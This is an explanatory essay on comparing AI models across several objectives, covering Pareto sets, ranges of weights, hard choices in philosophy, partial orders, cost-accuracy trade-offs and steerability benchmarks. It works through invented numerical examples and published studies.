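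Preference data similarly don't show how someone made a choice. If someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, she may prefer Lisbon, have picked arbitrarily, or have formed a preference while deliberating. The record of her choice is the same in all three cases. Adding a button for ties wouldn't help much, since people would probably press it for equal options, hard choices and cases where they weren't sure.

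Wang's remedy is to give an agent several weighted sums, each with a different but acceptable set of weights, and to let it prefer an option only if all of them agree. Suppose a hospital accepts any weight on helpfulness from 0.3 to 0.5. The totals are then

| Weight on helpfulness | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55 | 77 | 79.5 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 75 | 72.5 |

Each total is linear in the weight, so checking both ends of the range is enough. B and C beat A at both ends, so the hospital can drop A, even though A is in the Pareto set. C beats B at one end and loses at the other, so the hospital faces a hard choice between them. One more point of helpfulness for C would not settle it, because C would need more than five extra points to beat B at both ends.

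The example also shows that Wang's conclusion is too broad, because several weighted sums together can identify a hard choice even though one alone can't. The remedy still requires someone to decide that a weight of 0.5 is acceptable and 0.51 is not. A range of weights is easier to defend than a single weight, but its ends are just as arbitrary. Wang proposes the idea but has not tested it.

The argument doesn't directly cover language models, because Wang regards a chatbot that recommends Lisbon as predicting text rather than weighing objectives of its own. The argument therefore excludes many of the agents companies now use.

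### Must one option be better?

Someone still has to choose, since a company needs a model and a car in traffic can't leave every hard choice to its passenger. But the hospital can pick B without claiming that B is better than C, just as Raz's musician can take up the clarinet without claiming that law is a worse career.

This freedom can cause trouble in a series of choices. Suppose the hospital uses C and switches to a slightly worse version of B, since neither model is better than the other. Next year it switches to a slightly worse version of C for the same reason. Each switch was permissible, but the hospital now has a worse model than it started with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Broome's answer is that choosing a career in law over one in music also means choosing law over any less successful career in music. A hospital that follows this advice will reject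 any model worse than one it has already given up, unless it has changed its mind about the earlier choice.

Another reply is that hard choices only look like failures of comparison, because one option may be better without anyone knowing which. Wang disagrees, using the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Wang argues that the student would still have been torn even if he had known exactly what each choice would achieve.

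Broome thinks the cause is vagueness. Like "bald", "better" may have borderline cases, in which it is neither true nor false that one option is better. His argument relies on the principle that if it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then x is better. He compares this to weighing two things on scales, where the slightest tilt is enough to show which is heavier. Chang replies that the principle is plausible only for qualities that can be measured numerically, such as weight, and that it is hard to believe all values are like this.

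These explanations call for different responses from a buyer. If she lacks knowledge, a month's trial of both models may settle the matter. If "better" is vague, a more exact description of the job may help. If the models are incomparable or on a par, neither step will show which is better. Whichever explanation is right, a published lead of 75 to 72.5 may be more precise than the buyer's values.

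### How large is the Pareto set?

The simplest alternative to a combined score is to publish the Pareto set. It needs no weights and no common scale, because stretching an objective's scale never changes which models are better on it. Adding a copy of an objective doesn't change the set either. Model E, which reversed the order of B and C under min-max normalisation, can't remove either of them from the set.

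The drawback is that the set grows quickly with the number of objectives. Suppose 100 models have continuous scores that are independent across both models and objectives. With two objectives, sort the models by the first one. The model in place k is in the Pareto set only if it has the highest score on the other objective among the top k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected size of the set is therefore

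1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

With three objectives, the model in place k must be in the two-objective Pareto set of the top k models. Its chance is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/k, and adding these up gives 14.3. The same step extends the calculation to more objectives:

| Objectives | Expected models in the Pareto set, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 93.8 |

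Real scores are usually correlated, which shrinks the set because more models have another model that beats them on every objective. If three objectives are unrelated, one model beats the other on all three in 25% of pairs of models. This rises to about 64% if the scores are normally distributed and each pair of objectives has a correlation of 0.73, which is close to the median Epoch AI found between benchmarks. With a perfect correlation, only one model would remain in the set.

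Objectives that conflict have the opposite effect. If every gain in accuracy costs more, all 100 models are in the set.

Measurement error also tends to enlarge the set. Suppose one model is truly one point better than another on every objective, and each measured gap has a standard error of two points. If the errors are independent, the better model will score higher on both of two objectives only 48% of the time, and on all of ten objectives 2.5% of the time. An evaluator can remove some of the models that are in the set only because of measurement error by ignoring differences too small to be reliable, but has to choose the threshold.

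Somebody also has to choose the objectives, and a developer may want to add one on which its own weak model comes first.

### Accuracy against cost

With only two objectives, a chart can show the whole trade-off. The ARC Prize Foundation's public leaderboard for its ARC-AGI puzzles, for example, plots each system's score against its cost per task. A buyer can see which systems are both cheaper and more accurate than others, and how much extra accuracy costs.

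Take three invented systems:

| System | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 60% | $0.10 |
| Middle | 70% | $1.50 |
| Premium | 80% | $2.00 |

All three are in the Pareto set. But a company that randomly sends half its tasks to Budget and half to Premium solves 70% of them at an average of $1.05, so it doesn't need Middle. The same argument ruled out model D for a buyer who can mix models.

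Dividing cost by accuracy is a poor commensurating function if failures are expensive, because it leaves out what each failure costs. The ratio is $0.17 per solved task for Budget and $2.50 for Premium. But if each failed task costs the company $50 in staff time, the total cost per task is $20.10 with Budget and $12 with Premium. Premium becomes the better choice once a failure costs more than $9.50. A buyer may find that figure much easier to judge than an abstract weight on accuracy.

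The chart's author still has to define cost. The result of the comparison can depend on whether cost includes failed attempts and human checking, and on whose prices are used.

### Rankings that leave some pairs open

A partial order ranks some pairs of models and leaves others unranked. The hospital's range of weights produces one in which B and C both rank above A but are unranked against each other. The evaluator can choose any width from a single weight, which ranks or ties every pair, to the full range from 0 to 1, which ranks only the pairs in which one model is a Pareto improvement on the other.

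*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) builds partial orders of classifiers from their results on several data sets. In ordinary stochastic dominance, one classifier ranks above another only if the average of its transformed scores is at least as high under every increasing function, and strictly higher under at least one. Suppose one classifier scores 90 and 60 on two data sets, and another scores 55 and 85. Sorted from high to low, the results are 90 and 60 against 85 and 55. The first classifier is ahead in both positions, so it ranks higher even though it did worse on the second data set.

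Its average of 75 is still higher than the 67.5 of a second classifier that scored 70 and 65. But someone who wants above all to avoid poor results could prefer the second classifier, so stochastic dominance doesn't rank the two.

The generalised version covers several criteria and lets the evaluator add information about the sizes of differences where the scale supports it. If the evaluator accepts that equal gains in score are equally valuable, the classifier with scores of 90 and 60 ranks above the one with 70 and 65. The paper applies the method to 16 data sets and three criteria: accuracy, how well the classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, and the error in its predicted probabilities. It then tests which orderings in the sample are statistically significant.

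In 2024, Christoph Jansen and colleagues introduced the term "GSD-front" for the set of classifiers that no other classifier dominates in this generalised sense. This set can be smaller than the Pareto set because the comparison uses more information. The evaluator doesn't need to weight the criteria, but must decide which scales have meaningful differences.

### Letting the user set the weights

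A leaderboard can also publish every score and let each reader choose the weights, perhaps with sliders. Its designer still chooses the objectives, the scales and the starting position of the sliders, which some readers will never move. Readers who do move them may not know what range each score covers, and may give more weight to an objective that the designer has split into several parts.

A leaderboard with two objectives can list the rates of exchange at which the winner changes, instead of using abstract weights. A, B and C have two such rates, so a reader only has to decide which of three ranges her own rate falls in. Ten objectives would produce too many combinations to list.

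User weights suit private purchases better than public decisions, where one choice affects everyone. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, writing about government policy in the *LSE Public Policy Review*, argues that combining all costs and benefits into one measure of wellbeing settles moral questions on which reasonable people disagree. She wants public debate to draw on several measures instead. A health service choosing one model for every hospital could also use several measures to inform debate, though its board would eventually have to vote on a model.

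### Models with adjustable trade-offs

Developers can train versions of a model that make different trade-offs, and users can shift the balance by asking in the prompt for more caution or shorter answers. Sorensen and colleagues define a trade-off steerable benchmark to test whether a model can make such shifts.

Let F be a set of commensurating functions, and M_f the model after someone has steered it towards f. The model is steerable to F if, for all f and f′ in F,

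f(M_f) ≥ f(M_f′)

In words, steering the model towards a trade-off must give at least as good a result on that trade-off as steering it towards any other. The benchmark measures both this ability and how well the model does on the objectives. One possible score is the sum

Σ f(M_f), over all f in F

Suppose A, B and C are three settings of one model, and F contains three weighted sums:

| Weight on helpfulness | A | B | C |
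|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 78 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 75 | 72.5 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 72 | 62 |

Perfect steering gives 83 + 75 + 80 = 238, while a model stuck at B would get 225. A model that always scores 85 on both objectives gets 255 without responding to steering. It also meets the definition of steerable, because both sides of the inequality are equal. Ranking it first is reasonable, since it beats the adjustable model on all three trade-offs, but its 255 isn't evidence of steerability. Subtracting the total for the best single setting would isolate the benefit of steering, which is 13 points for the adjustable model and zero for the fixed one.

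The result also depends on which functions are in F. Sorensen and colleagues note that the benchmark should include the kinds of trade-off that people will want when they use the model. A function with a wider range of scores would have more influence on the sum, just as an objective with a wider range has more influence on a weighted average.

### Hypervolume and expected utility

Sorensen and colleagues mention two related measures, the hypervolume indicator and the expected utility metric. Hypervolume is the size of the region made up of points that at least one of the model's settings matches or beats on all objectives. The region begins at a reference point, which the evaluator has to choose. With two objectives and a reference point of (0, 0), each setting covers a rectangle. C covers 55 × 90 = 4,950, B adds 15 × 80 = 1,200, and A adds 20 × 40 = 800, for a total of 6,950 out of a possible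 10,000.

Hypervolume can count settings that no weighted sum would select. If D (70, 60) replaces B, the total is 6,650, which is 300 more than A and C cover without it. But each setting's contribution depends on the reference point. With B back in place and a reference point of (0, 0), removing A lowers the total by 800 and removing C lowers it by 550. If the region instead starts at a harmlessness of 30, removing A lowers the total by only 200, while removing C still lowers it by 550. For a single fixed model and a reference point of (0, 0), hypervolume is the product of the scores, so it ranks models in the same order as the geometric mean.

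Expected utility is the average score users get if each picks the setting that best fits their own trade-off. If users' weights on helpfulness are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average is 80.3 for A, B and C, compared with 75 for B alone. Replacing B with D gives 79.7, the same as A and C without D, because no user who scores settings by a weighted sum would pick D. The evaluator has to choose how users' weights are distributed and what form their trade-offs take.

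Both measures credit a model for its settings, whether or not users can reach them. If a user asks for caution and gets the most helpful setting instead, the hypervolume stays the same, but the sum Σ f(M_f) falls.

### Two datasets for testing steerability

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no standard benchmark of this kind for language models. In *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), Adams, Hu and colleagues rebuilt two existing datasets to fill the gap.

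The Moral Integrity Corpus contains moral questions from Reddit with chatbot answers. For each answer, three people had each written a related moral rule, said whether the answer agreed with it, and named the values involved, such as care, fairness or authority. For each value, Adams and colleagues scored an annotation +1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and 0 otherwise, then added the three scores and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. HelpSteer2 needed less work because people had already rated its answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

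A user's target is a list of desired levels, such as 1 for care and 0 for authority. The correct choice is the answer whose labels are closest to the target in straight-line distance. This is also a commensurating function, but a higher score on an objective doesn't always raise the combined score. That makes sense for verbosity, where a target of 0.5 selects a medium-length answer, but rarely for correctness, where the same target selects a half-correct answer over a fully correct one.

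Adams and colleagues compared two ways of steering. One describes the target to a language model and lets it choose an answer. In the other, the model scores all the answers on each attribute, with five similar examples as a guide, and a formula then picks the answer closest to the target. The table gives the share of correct choices, averaged over a sample of targets:

| Dataset | Model | Target in the prompt | Scores and formula |
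|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama, 70 billion | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 3 billion | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 70 billion | 57.2% | 68.4% |

HelpSteer2 has two answers per prompt, so guessing would give 50%, and most of these results are not far above that. The prompt method also got worse as targets included more attributes, and it fell to chance on HelpSteer2 when targets included all five.

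Adams and colleagues consider their differences statistically significant because they averaged over up to 117,649 targets for the moral dataset. But every target uses the same 336 moral questions or 500 HelpSteer2 prompts. For a single target, 500 prompts give a standard error of about 2.2 points, and adding targets can't remove the error from the choice of prompts. The 11-point gap for the larger model on HelpSteer2 is convincing, but the gaps of three to four points on the moral dataset are weaker evidence.

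The tests cover only the choice between existing answers. A model that chooses well might still be unable to write an answer with the balance a user wants.

### Which objectives conflict?

A dial for trading off two objectives is unnecessary if one model can improve on both. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether developers can predict this before training. They used MODPO, which trains a separate version of a model for each weight on helpfulness, with the remaining weight on a second objective.

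They took two measurements in advance. The conflict rate is the share of answer pairs in which one answer is better for helpfulness and the other is better for the second objective. The correlation shows whether the starting model's more helpful answers also tend to score higher on the second objective. After training, they counted the weights at which both objectives had improved:

| Second objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Both improved |
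|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer (human ratings)* | | | |
| Correctness | 0.98 | 3% | At all five weights |
| Coherence | 0.91 | 7% | At all five weights |
| Complexity | 0.10 | 20% | At two of five |
| Longer answers | −0.16 | 23% | At one weight |
| Shorter answers | 0.16 | 77% | Never |
| *UltraFeedback (GPT-4 ratings)* | | | |
| Honesty | 0.85 | 18% | Never |
| Instruction-following | 0.88 | 16% | Never |
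| Truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | Never |

The measurements correctly predicted the results for HelpSteer, though most people could have guessed that correctness correlates with helpfulness and that brevity may not. For UltraFeedback, high correlations predicted that both objectives would improve, but at least one did not.

Tsoi and Dönmez found a likely reason in the answers. Some of the UltraFeedback models wrote about 970 words on average, and over 95% of their answers repeated a four-word sequence. When the researchers generated new answers with limits on repetition, the average length fell by more than half and the scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The HelpSteer scores barely changed. At least part of the apparent conflict therefore came from how the models generated text. But the same reward model scored both sets of answers, so the experiment can't show whether the new answers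 were better or the reward model just gives repetitive text lower scores.

The study trained each version only once and used models with 7 billion parameters, so the results may differ for larger models. A developer could still use the measurements as a quick first check, then read some of the answers before concluding that two objectives conflict.

Where objectives do conflict, training a version for every possible weight would be expensive. Tsoi and Dönmez trained versions at six weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, then tried to cover the weights in between. They either used the version with the nearest weight or averaged the trained parameters of the two neighbouring versions. The table shows the average difference from a model trained directly for the target weight:

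| Method | Gap in helpfulness score | Gap in harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest version | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Average of two versions | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Averaging has the smaller combined gap, but that comparison treats one point as equally important on every reward model's scale. Neither method reliably matched direct training.

Putting more weight on helpfulness also made these models less harmless, so a user who can set the weight freely can remove much of a model's caution. Sorensen and colleagues want models that people can adjust within an acceptable range. The developer or a regulator has to set the limits of that range, and so decide how much harmlessness a user may trade for helpfulness.
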